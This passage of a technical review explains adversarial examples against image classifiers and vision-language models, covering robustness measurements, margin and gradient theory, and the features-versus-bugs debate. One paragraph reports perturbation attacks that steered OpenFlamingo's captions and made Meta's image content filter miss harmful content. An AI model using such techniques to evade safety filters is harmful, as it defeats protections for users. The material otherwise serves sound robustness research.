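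That is an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but the two budgets aren't quite comparable. CLIP models usually enlarge small pictures to 224 × 224 pixels, and an attacker who works on the enlarged version can change 49 times as many values.

Adversarial training helps CLIP too. In the same comparison, three adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models kept 33% to 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies of 65% to 79%. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports one such baseline with 52.75% clean accuracy, 32.69% under PGD and 30.64% under AutoAttack, also at 1/255.

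Some newer defences correct each image's features at inference without changing CLIP's weights. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) adds weak and strong random noise to the image, measures how far each moves its features, and uses the difference to set the strength of the correction. It reports about 60% accuracy over 12 datasets at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255.

But their attacker computes the adversarial image for plain CLIP, without using the correction, so this isn't a white-box test of the whole system. Accuracy that stays flat while the budget grows sixteenfold is also a warning sign.

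Low numerical precision can also make these models look more robust than they are. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that attacks on CLIP are significantly stronger with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, which save memory on large models.

This may be part of why the results for full vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, look so mild. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two of them on 500 questions, using 16-bit numbers:

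| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 36.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% |

The attack on LLaVA is much more likely to have been weak than LLaVA is to be far more robust than the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard. Llama's accuracy goes back up at the largest budget, which wouldn't happen under a thorough attack, though with 500 questions the margin of error is three or four points. The attacks took as few as five steps, and the scoring accepted any answer that contained a correct answer or formed part of one. Llama's clean score was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, so something in the set-up probably didn't suit the model.

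Other work suggests the same. LLaVA processes images with a CLIP encoder closely related to the model that lost nearly all its accuracy at 1/255. Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which changes of 1/255 were enough to control the captions written by OpenFlamingo, another open model. They also cite a test of Meta's content filter for images, in which PGD at 8/255 raised the filter's error rate on harmful content from 21% to 70%.

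### Vision transformers and larger training sets

Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, and they overtook older convolutional networks in clean accuracy after training on very large datasets. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) tested whether the design or the extra data made models more robust. They compared transformers with ordinary ResNets and with Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are convolutional networks also pretrained on a very large dataset. The attack budgets were 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.062 for ImageNet, or about 8/255 and 16/255. Each attack used 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy before the attack was 100%.

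| Data and network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L-16 | 99.1% | 56.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, BiT-M-R101x3 | 98.7% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 93.8% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-L-16, 512-pixel images | 85.4% | 29.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, BiT-M-R152x4 | 85.3% | 60.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

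Auto-PGD reduced the accuracy of all 15 models in the study to 0.0%. Judged by FGSM alone, the large BiT model on CIFAR-10 would have looked robust, because it withstood 85% of the attacks. ResNet-50's accuracy also fell to zero under PGD at almost 16/255, which is further evidence that the Inception result came from something particular to the attack used on Inception or to the Inception family of models.

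The architectures differ in which changes fool them. Adversarial examples for one BiT model fooled ViT-L-16 less than 16% of the time on every dataset. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, measured similar transfer between ImageNet models at 16/255, using an attack designed to transfer between architectures. Images computed on one standardly trained model left others with an average accuracy of 32.88%. That loss is serious, but much smaller than the near-total loss when the attacker has the model's own gradient.

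## Why a small change is enough: dimension, gradients and margins

Accuracy falls to zero at 8/255 only if almost every image lies within that distance of a decision boundary. The distance depends on how far the correct class's score exceeds each wrong class's score, and on how fast an attacker can reduce that margin by changing the pixels.

### When an image survives

Suppose that the network is linear near the image. The gap between the correct logit and a wrong one then falls by at most ε times the dual norm of the gap's gradient, for the same reason that FGSM's linear gain is ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. The image survives only if, for every wrong class j,

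(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇ₓ(z_y − z_j)‖∗ > ε

For an ℓ∞ budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Take the cat photograph with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship, and suppose that this sum is 40 for the gap to dog and 200 for the gap to ship:

| Wrong class | Gap | Dual norm of the gap's gradient | Quotient | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 40 | 0.025 | 6.4 |
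| Ship | 3 | 200 | 0.015 | 3.8 |

The attack fails with a budget of three grey levels but succeeds with four, and with eight the attacker can reach either wrong label. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change these results, because the margin and the gradient both grow tenfold. A large margin therefore protects an image only if the gradient is small in comparison.

Real networks aren't linear, but Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a version of the condition for any classifier whose logits have continuous gradients. Their version replaces the gradient's dual norm at the image with the largest value of that norm within a distance R of the image. No change smaller than both R and the resulting quotient can flip the label. The proof adds up the change in the gap along the straight line from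 the original image to the altered one, using the largest norm to limit how fast the gap can change along that line.

In the example, suppose the norm for ship can reach 400 within five grey levels of the photograph, and the norm for dog can reach 100. The quotients drop to 0.0075 for ship and 0.01 for dog, so the nearest adversarial example is at least 1.9 grey levels away. It may be much further, since the bound assumes the steepest gradient all along the line. The bound is exact for a linear classifier.

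*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) writes the same bound with a local Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the gap can change near the image. A recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), also builds its general guarantee from a margin and a Lipschitz constant. The steepest slope anywhere in the input space is a poor estimate of the slope near a typical image, because a good classifier should be almost flat within a class and change sharply between classes. In experiments, Hein and Andriushchenko found local constants up to eight times smaller than global ones, which makes the guaranteed distance up to eight times larger.

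### Why accuracy can fall below chance

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that pass the test for every wrong class. Under this definition, it can fall below the 10% chance level on CIFAR-10.

A classifier that ignores the image and always answers "cat" keeps its 10% accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set under any attack. Its gradient with respect to the image is zero everywhere, so no change to a cat photograph can reduce the margin between "cat" and the other classes. A network that responds to its input lacks this protection, because the attacker uses each image's correct label to compute a separate change that lowers that label's score.

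Knowing the label matters a great deal. If the attacker had to add the same pattern to every 3 and 7, a pattern that pushed the 3s across the logistic regression's boundary would push the 7s further onto their own side. Accuracy would then fall to about 50%, instead of the 1% that Goodfellow and colleagues measured.

More classes make an image easier to misclassify, because the true class must outscore nine others in CIFAR-10 and 999 in ImageNet. The outcome depends on the wrong class with the smallest ratio of margin to gradient norm.

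### Many small changes that add up

Why should the quotients be so small? Goodfellow and colleagues' answer begins with the number of pixels. Suppose a two-class classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change each term of the sum by 0.01 × 8/255, or 0.00031. How far the score moves depends on the signs of the changes:

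- aligned with the weights: 3,072 × 0.00031 = 0.96
- chosen at random: √3,072 × 0.00031 = 0.017, typically

The aligned change moves the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far as a typical change with random signs, because aligned changes all add up while random ones mostly cancel out. The chance that random signs would move the score by even a fifth of the aligned amount is less than one in 10²⁶. A typical random change would have to move each value by about 440 grey levels to match the aligned change, but a pixel value can move by at most 255.

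This explains why random noise barely affects networks that PGD breaks almost completely within the same limit. It also explains why training on noisy images helps so little, because zero-mean noise does not change the score on average. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST digits with noise as large as the attack's budget. FGSM then caused an error rate of 86.2% in the network trained with random-sign noise and 90.4% in the one trained with uniform noise, compared with 89.4% in a network trained without noise.

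If n weights have an average magnitude of m, the aligned change moves the score by εmn. This movement grows with the number of pixels while the largest change to any single pixel stays at ε, so on this account a linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", because the model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if the picture contains other signals that are much stronger.

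### How gradients grow with image size

The product εmn grows in proportion to n only if the weights stay the same size, and in practice they don't. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that developers normally start training from random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. The aligned change then grows like n/√n = √n.

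With weights of exactly 1/√n, a budget of 8/255 moves the score by 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and by 12.2 for an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels. The score stays about the same size, so flipping the larger image's classification takes about one-seventh of the budget.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds for deep networks, under these assumptions:

1. The units are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, and they switch off half of their inputs regardless of the weights.
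2. The units form layers, and each path through the network visits a layer at most once.
3. Each weight has an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit.
4. Weights in different layers are independent, and weights within a unit are uncorrelated.

The result doesn't depend on the number or width of the layers. A bigger network has more paths from a pixel to a logit, but the weights along each path are smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly. The same is true of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, which most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests use, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the principle to extend to them.

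These assumptions describe a network before training, so the researchers tested whether the scaling also holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size. The enlargement added no information, and clean accuracy didn't depend on image size. But the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grew like √n, which makes it eight times as large at 256 pixels as at 32, and the networks became easier to attack.

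Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence, slowing the growth and eventually stopping it. Clean accuracy barely fell at first, but it was declining by the time the dependence was nearly gone.

In a separate comparison of CIFAR-10 networks, the average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost perfectly across different training methods. This supports the survival condition, but only for small changes. The budget in this comparison was 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 grey levels, and the test with enlarged images used 0.2 of a grey level. A linear approximation that works for changes this small could still fail at eight grey levels.

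### Networks with random weights

A series of theorems addresses whether a network needs training to have adversarial examples. The networks have random weights and a single output whose sign is the predicted label. Since they are untrained, an "adversarial example" here is just a nearby input that gets the opposite label. The theorems use ℓ2 distance and hold for nearly every draw of the weights.

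In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that for any fixed input x with d values, following the gradient flips the label within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The result holds for any collection of inputs, including those that some other classifier could label robustly, so the vulnerability comes from the network rather than the data.

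For an image x with d pixel values, the distance ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square pixel value. It is about 0.5 for a picture of medium brightness at any resolution, and 0.5 is also the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough when there are two layers. If x is scaled to have length √d, three facts hold with high probability:

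- The output is of constant size, because the positive and negative contributions of the units mostly cancel.
- The gradient's length is also constant.
- Moving the input by one unit changes the gradient by only about 1/√d.

Suppose an input has 3,072 values and a length of 55, the output is 1, and the gradient has length 1. A step of length 2 against the gradient should bring the output to −1. Ignoring the constants in the theorem, the gradient changes by about 2/55, or 4% of its length, during the step, so the output ends within about 0.07 of −1. The step is long enough to flip the label, but it is less than 4% of the input's length, and the network is almost linear over that distance.

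Bubeck and colleagues also ran the attack on random networks with up to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer, a single step flipped the output for every input once the input dimension and the layer width both exceeded 50. The attack also succeeded on every input to deeper networks, but only at larger sizes.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the proof to any fixed depth. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump when a unit switches on or off, but in a wide network each jump is small compared with the whole gradient. But if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network computes nearly the same output for every input, so changing the input does not flip the classification.

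Bartlett and colleagues' proof fails if one layer is exponentially wider than another. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed this restriction by proving that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, without requiring this in every direction. For convolutional networks, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist but gave no way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that one gradient step finds them at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d. A random linear classifier also needs a change of about that size, so the distance is close to the smallest possible.

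| Theorem | Networks covered | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected ReLU, each layer much narrower than the last | Many tiny gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth units or ReLU, less than exponentially wide; with ReLU, also wider than the input | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected ReLU, fixed depth, no layer far narrower than the rest | One gradient step |
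| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any kind of unit, any large width | One gradient step |
| *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* | Convolutional ReLU, fixed depth, any width | None given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth units but not ReLU, fixed depth, width limited from layer to layer | One gradient step |

None of these theorems covers a trained network, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity. Still, the distances in the theorems match the measured ones surprisingly well. Attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 removed nearly all the accuracy of MadryLab's standardly trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The theorems leave their constants unspecified, so the comparison is meaningful only to an order of magnitude.

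Daniely and Schacham ran a smaller version of this comparison. They trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with the images scaled so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of the 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. These distances were somewhat larger than ‖x‖/√d, but still small compared with the images' length of 28.

### Linear models without adversarial examples

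Linearity and many inputs are not enough to make an image classifier vulnerable to small changes. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) constructed a linear classifier that resists them. Their images have 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which would make a person unsure of the class too.

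Their main criticism is that Goodfellow and colleagues looked at the change in the score without comparing it to the score itself, which can also grow with the number of pixels. The earlier example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 shows what is at stake. Suppose that every pixel value lies 0.5 above or below mid-grey, and measure the score from its value on a plain grey image:

| Relation between the weights and the picture | Score | Greatest change at 8/255 |
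|---|---|---|
| Signs unrelated | typically 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Signs match at every pixel | 15.4 | 0.96 |

Both rows have the same number of pixels, size of weights and budget, but the attacker can easily flip the score in the first row and can remove only 6% of it in the second. A large number of inputs therefore helps the attacker only when the weights match the picture poorly, as random weights do.

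Tanay and Griffin tested the effect of image size on 3s and 7s from MNIST, at the original 28 × 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 × 200. Linear classifiers had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, the attack needed a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly over the image, these come to about 42 and 40 grey levels per pixel, so enlarging the images hardly affected how much each pixel had to change.

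This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 result, where enlarging the images did make networks more vulnerable. The difference probably comes from how the weights adapted to the larger images. When each pixel becomes 64 copies, dividing each weight by 64 leaves the classifier's behaviour and ℓ1 norm unchanged. Random starting weights shrink only by a factor of eight, which makes the norm eight times as large. Tanay and Griffin used support vector machines with fairly strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights that favours dividing them by 64. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also saw the effect of size disappear under strong regularisation, so the two experiments are compatible.

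Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the decision boundary tilts. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data barely vary changes almost no predictions, but it can bring the boundary very close to the images.

In one calculated example, the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle along the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the labels the classifier assigns. If that direction is also unrelated to the difference between the classes, the same tilt brings the average image of each class about six times closer to the boundary. The two classifiers would have nearly the same clean accuracy, but the more tilted one would be much easier to fool.

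The analysis is exact for linear classifiers but more of an analogy for deep networks. It still fits the survival condition, since tilting shrinks the gap between the classes without shrinking the gradient. Unlike the dimension argument, it also explains why two linear models with equally large weights and equally good accuracy can differ greatly in robustness.

### How linear trained networks are

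A second objection is that trained networks aren't linear enough for the argument to apply. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and their algorithm finds every piece that a straight line through the input space crosses. They applied it to lines between images and their FGSM adversarial examples, using networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

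The lines crossed many pieces. In one set of results for standardly trained networks, the FGSM direction typically crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random direction, though for a quarter of the lines the ratio was 0.99 or less. The linear explanation could still hold if all the pieces had nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. These differed by more than 250% on average. They conclude that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

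It does rule out the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial example lie on the same linear piece. A weaker version is harder to dismiss, because FGSM only needs the score to keep moving in the right direction along one line, and the gradient can change a great deal without affecting that. For example, adding a component 2.5 times as long as the original gradient, at right angles to the step, changes the gradient by 250% but leaves the score's rate of change along the line the same. With 3,072 input dimensions, there are 3,071 independent directions in which such a component can lie. Montanari and Wu's proof relies on this distinction, but it covers only networks with random weights.

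Their other finding is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Adversarially trained networks crossed up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input, so the more robust networks were also the more linear ones. This is consistent with the survival condition, because a network can be linear near an image and still robust there if its slope is small compared with its margin. Near-linearity makes an adversarial example easy to find, but a small change can produce one only if the slope is large enough relative to the margin.

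### Why many steps succeed where one fails

A single step can work only if the gradient at the original image remains a useful direction to follow over the whole distance. An attack with many steps needs much less. Daniely and Schacham's proof shows only that the gradient stays large everywhere near the input, not that it keeps its direction.

Suppose the correct class leads by 3 logits and the gradient of this gap has an ℓ2 length of at least 10 at every point within 0.3 of the image. An attacker who follows the gradient downhill in tiny steps for a total distance of 0.3 lowers the gap by at least 3, however often the gradient turns. A single step of 0.3 may lower the gap by less, or even raise it, because the gradient can turn partway through the step.

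PGD only approximates this path, since its steps have a finite length and it must stay inside the allowed set. The usual budgets are large enough for it to succeed by a less direct path. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 permits changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 at which MadryLab's network had already lost nearly all its accuracy. On Mądry and colleagues' two standardly trained networks, PGD succeeded where FGSM had failed on roughly three in ten images. Those images had adversarial examples within the budget, but not where the first gradient pointed.

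With a smaller perturbation budget, the attack can waste less of it and has to follow changes in the gradient's direction more closely. That may be why the number of steps mattered so much in Huang and colleagues' tests with budgets below one grey level.

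## Why standard training leaves models exposed, and whether it must

Adversarial training makes networks of the same design far more robust on the same images, so the fact that a small change to nearly any image can cause an error must be partly due to what networks learn in standard training. Researchers disagree about which part of that learning is responsible, and about how much of the vulnerability better training could remove.

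### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, even one too faint for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many adversarial examples work by changing such patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image to make y · f(x) as low as the budget allows. If the average is 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, it becomes −0.2, and the feature now points to the wrong class. They call a feature like this non-robust.

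Such a feature can be the best one available. Suppose the average images of two classes differ in two directions. In the first direction, the averages are 1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In the second, the averages are 0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 500. A typical image from the class with positive averages scores 1 + 25 = 26, and an attacker who shifts it by −0.1 along the second direction lowers the score to −24.

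Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain non-robust features by trying to remove them from CIFAR-10. They recorded the activations of an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer for each training image. For each one, they then altered a different, randomly chosen training image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations. They gave the altered image the label of the image whose activations it matched. This "robust dataset" should contain mainly the features that the robust network used. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from a network with standard training.

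| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ2 of 0.25 | PGD, ℓ2 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset produced a network that kept more than half of its clean accuracy under attack at the smaller budget, even though no images were attacked during its training. But the robustness came indirectly from adversarial training, because the dataset was built using an adversarially trained network.

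The effect also fades at larger budgets. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks. The network trained on the robust dataset kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

### Learning from wrong labels

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to push each training image towards a target class, then labelled the image with that class. Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. The researchers trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with the correct labels.

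With randomly chosen target classes, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy. In another version, each label moved to the next class, so every cat was labelled "deer". A network that learned from this set what cats look like to people would call every clean cat a deer and score close to zero. The new network instead labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly. It must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned also held for unmodified photographs. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% and 33.4% when they repeated the two versions.

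*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published that year, pointed out that PGD might also strengthen robust features slightly, and that a network could learn from those. A linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features reached 23.5% test accuracy after training on the randomly labelled set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure appears to come from a version of ImageNet. Against the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%, leakage could account for more than a third of the result. On the set with shifted labels, the same classifier reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so leakage doesn't explain the result for that set.

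Wallace (2019, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images have no adversarial changes. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labeled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these reached 49.7%. On Wallace's view, the labels leak information about the network that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but say it supports their account. If a network labels a horse on grass a "frog", they argue, the label conveys that green backgrounds predict frogs, which helps a new network only if the pattern is real.

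*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) posed the most serious challenge by constructing adversarial examples that contain no learnable features. The attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class while lowering ten other networks' loss for the correct class, so it searches for a change that fools only the target network.

| ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Clean accuracy after training on the attacked images |
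|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

So almost every image also had an adversarial example that exploited a quirk of one network. Nakkiran calls these bugs and shows they can arise even when the data has no fragile patterns. In a toy dataset of all-black and all-white images, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong, a simple classifier could resist changes of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a ResNet-18 trained until it also fitted the wrong labels could be fooled on almost every image by a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

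Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fixing the bugs won't be enough, not that all adversarial examples come from features. Crawford and colleagues tested how often each kind occurs. They ran each attacked image through four other networks trained the same way from different random weights, and counted the adversarial example as a bug if those networks' outputs barely changed. The table uses their loosest threshold, which allows the outputs to move by less than a tenth of the usual distance between the two classes.

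| ℓ∞ budget | Bugs among successful attacks, standard training | Bugs among successful attacks, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | 3.5% |

At the usual budget, PGD on a standardly trained network almost always changes patterns that other networks use too. It tends to miss bugs, the weaknesses specific to one network, although Nakkiran's attack found them at the same budget on nearly every image. Training therefore has to remove both weaknesses to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues tried a training method that favours flat regions of the loss, and it reduced the share of bugs. Accuracy at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, but at 8/255 it was still only 0.6%.

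They also used the test to explain why the robust dataset works so poorly at 8/255. Over 90% of the successful attacks on the network trained on it changed shared patterns, so the network had apparently learned fragile features again from images that were supposed to lack them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features should count as features. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust datasets without labels, using methods such as filling in hidden parts of an image, and then fitted a linear classifier to what the networks had learned. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave with every method, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to training with labels.

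That makes them less interesting as facts about images, but it hardly weakens the explanation for the classifiers discussed here. Nearly all of these classifiers were trained with labels, so a shortcut that works only for supervised learning is still enough to make them vulnerable.

### What gradient descent prefers

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, and gradient descent reaches some of them much more readily than others. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. It often helps a network generalise, but two sets of theorems show that it can also lead training to a vulnerable network even when a robust one exists.

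Both concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes, trained on the logistic or exponential loss with infinitely small steps. Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and their direction settles. Earlier work had shown that it settles on a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

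Here N is the network's output and θ stands for all its weights. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, though it need not be the minimum.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, consider m training examples, each a vector of d values with ℓ2 norm √d. For their first theorem, they assume that the inner product of any two examples is at most cd, for a constant c below 1. They prove that there is then a network, with at least m hidden units, that classifies every example correctly and whose label for any example flips only after an ℓ2 change of more than (1 − c)√d/4. Their construction uses one hidden unit per example, which switches on only for that example.

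The other theorem concerns the networks that training finds. It assumes that each class makes up at least a share q of the examples and that

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(M + 1))

where M is the largest inner product between two different examples, ignoring its sign. Every stationary point is then vulnerable to a change of length at most proportional to √(d/(q²m)). The same change, added to one class and subtracted from the other, flips every training example, and it works for every network that training might reach.

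CIFAR-10 is far from meeting these assumptions. Even if its images were exactly orthogonal, the limit for 3,072 values per image would be 1,024 training images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The theorem also covers only training images. In experiments, however, Vardi and colleagues found that the same change flips the classification of almost all the examples in much larger datasets.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limits by assuming that the data forms k clusters. Each cluster has a single label and a centre of length √d, and its examples scatter around the centre with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each direction. The centres must be nearly orthogonal and not too numerous:

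k(M + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10

where M now refers to the centres. Given at least k(ln d)² training examples, and fewer than a very large upper limit, the trained network classifies new examples accurately. A robust network exists that needs a change of more than √d/8 to flip a typical example. But training leads to a network that a change of length proportional to √(d/k) can fool on nearly all new examples, as long as each label covers a fixed share of the clusters.

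Suppose the data form 100 clusters with almost no scatter in 10,000 dimensions, and the cluster centres are exactly orthogonal and have length 100. A network with one unit per cluster responds only to the cluster an example belongs to, and flipping its answer takes a change of length at least 50. A linear classifier that adds up all 100 centres, each with the sign of its label, is just as accurate. But it responds to changes in all 100 directions at once, so a change of length 10 is enough to flip its answer. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained network, though not linear, is vulnerable in the same way.

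The result does not depend on the width of the network, so a larger hidden layer wouldn't help. But it assumes very high dimension. At CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the condition allows only 16 orthogonal clusters when σ is 0.01, and none when σ is 1. So the theorems show that standard training can miss an available robust solution, but they don't show that this happens on photographs.

### Features that share neurons

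A more recent proposal is that superposition makes networks easier to attack. In superposition, a layer with 512 neurons can represent more than 512 features by giving each one a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but they give an attacker more ways to change the output.

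Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. If an image activates two of them at strength 1, the target's reading is off by 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. An attacker who can activate all 50 at strength 0.2 shifts the reading by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. Such networks store more features when the features are rarer in the data. As superposition increased, attacks generally did more damage, although the damage dropped when the network arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

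Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot directly change superposition in a real network, so with ResNet-18 on ImageNet they could test only how robustness affects superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders did this more accurately for more robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition.

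*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derives the best attack on a small linear network with overlapping class directions. PGD found nearly the same attack, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 between the two. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more similar.

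The match with PGD is only limited evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. In a linear network the derived attack is the gradient of the gap between two classes, so PGD should find it with or without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also concludes that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for the vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The logistic regression that FGSM fooled on 99% of MNIST's 3s and 7s shows that it isn't necessary, because that model has a single output and no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

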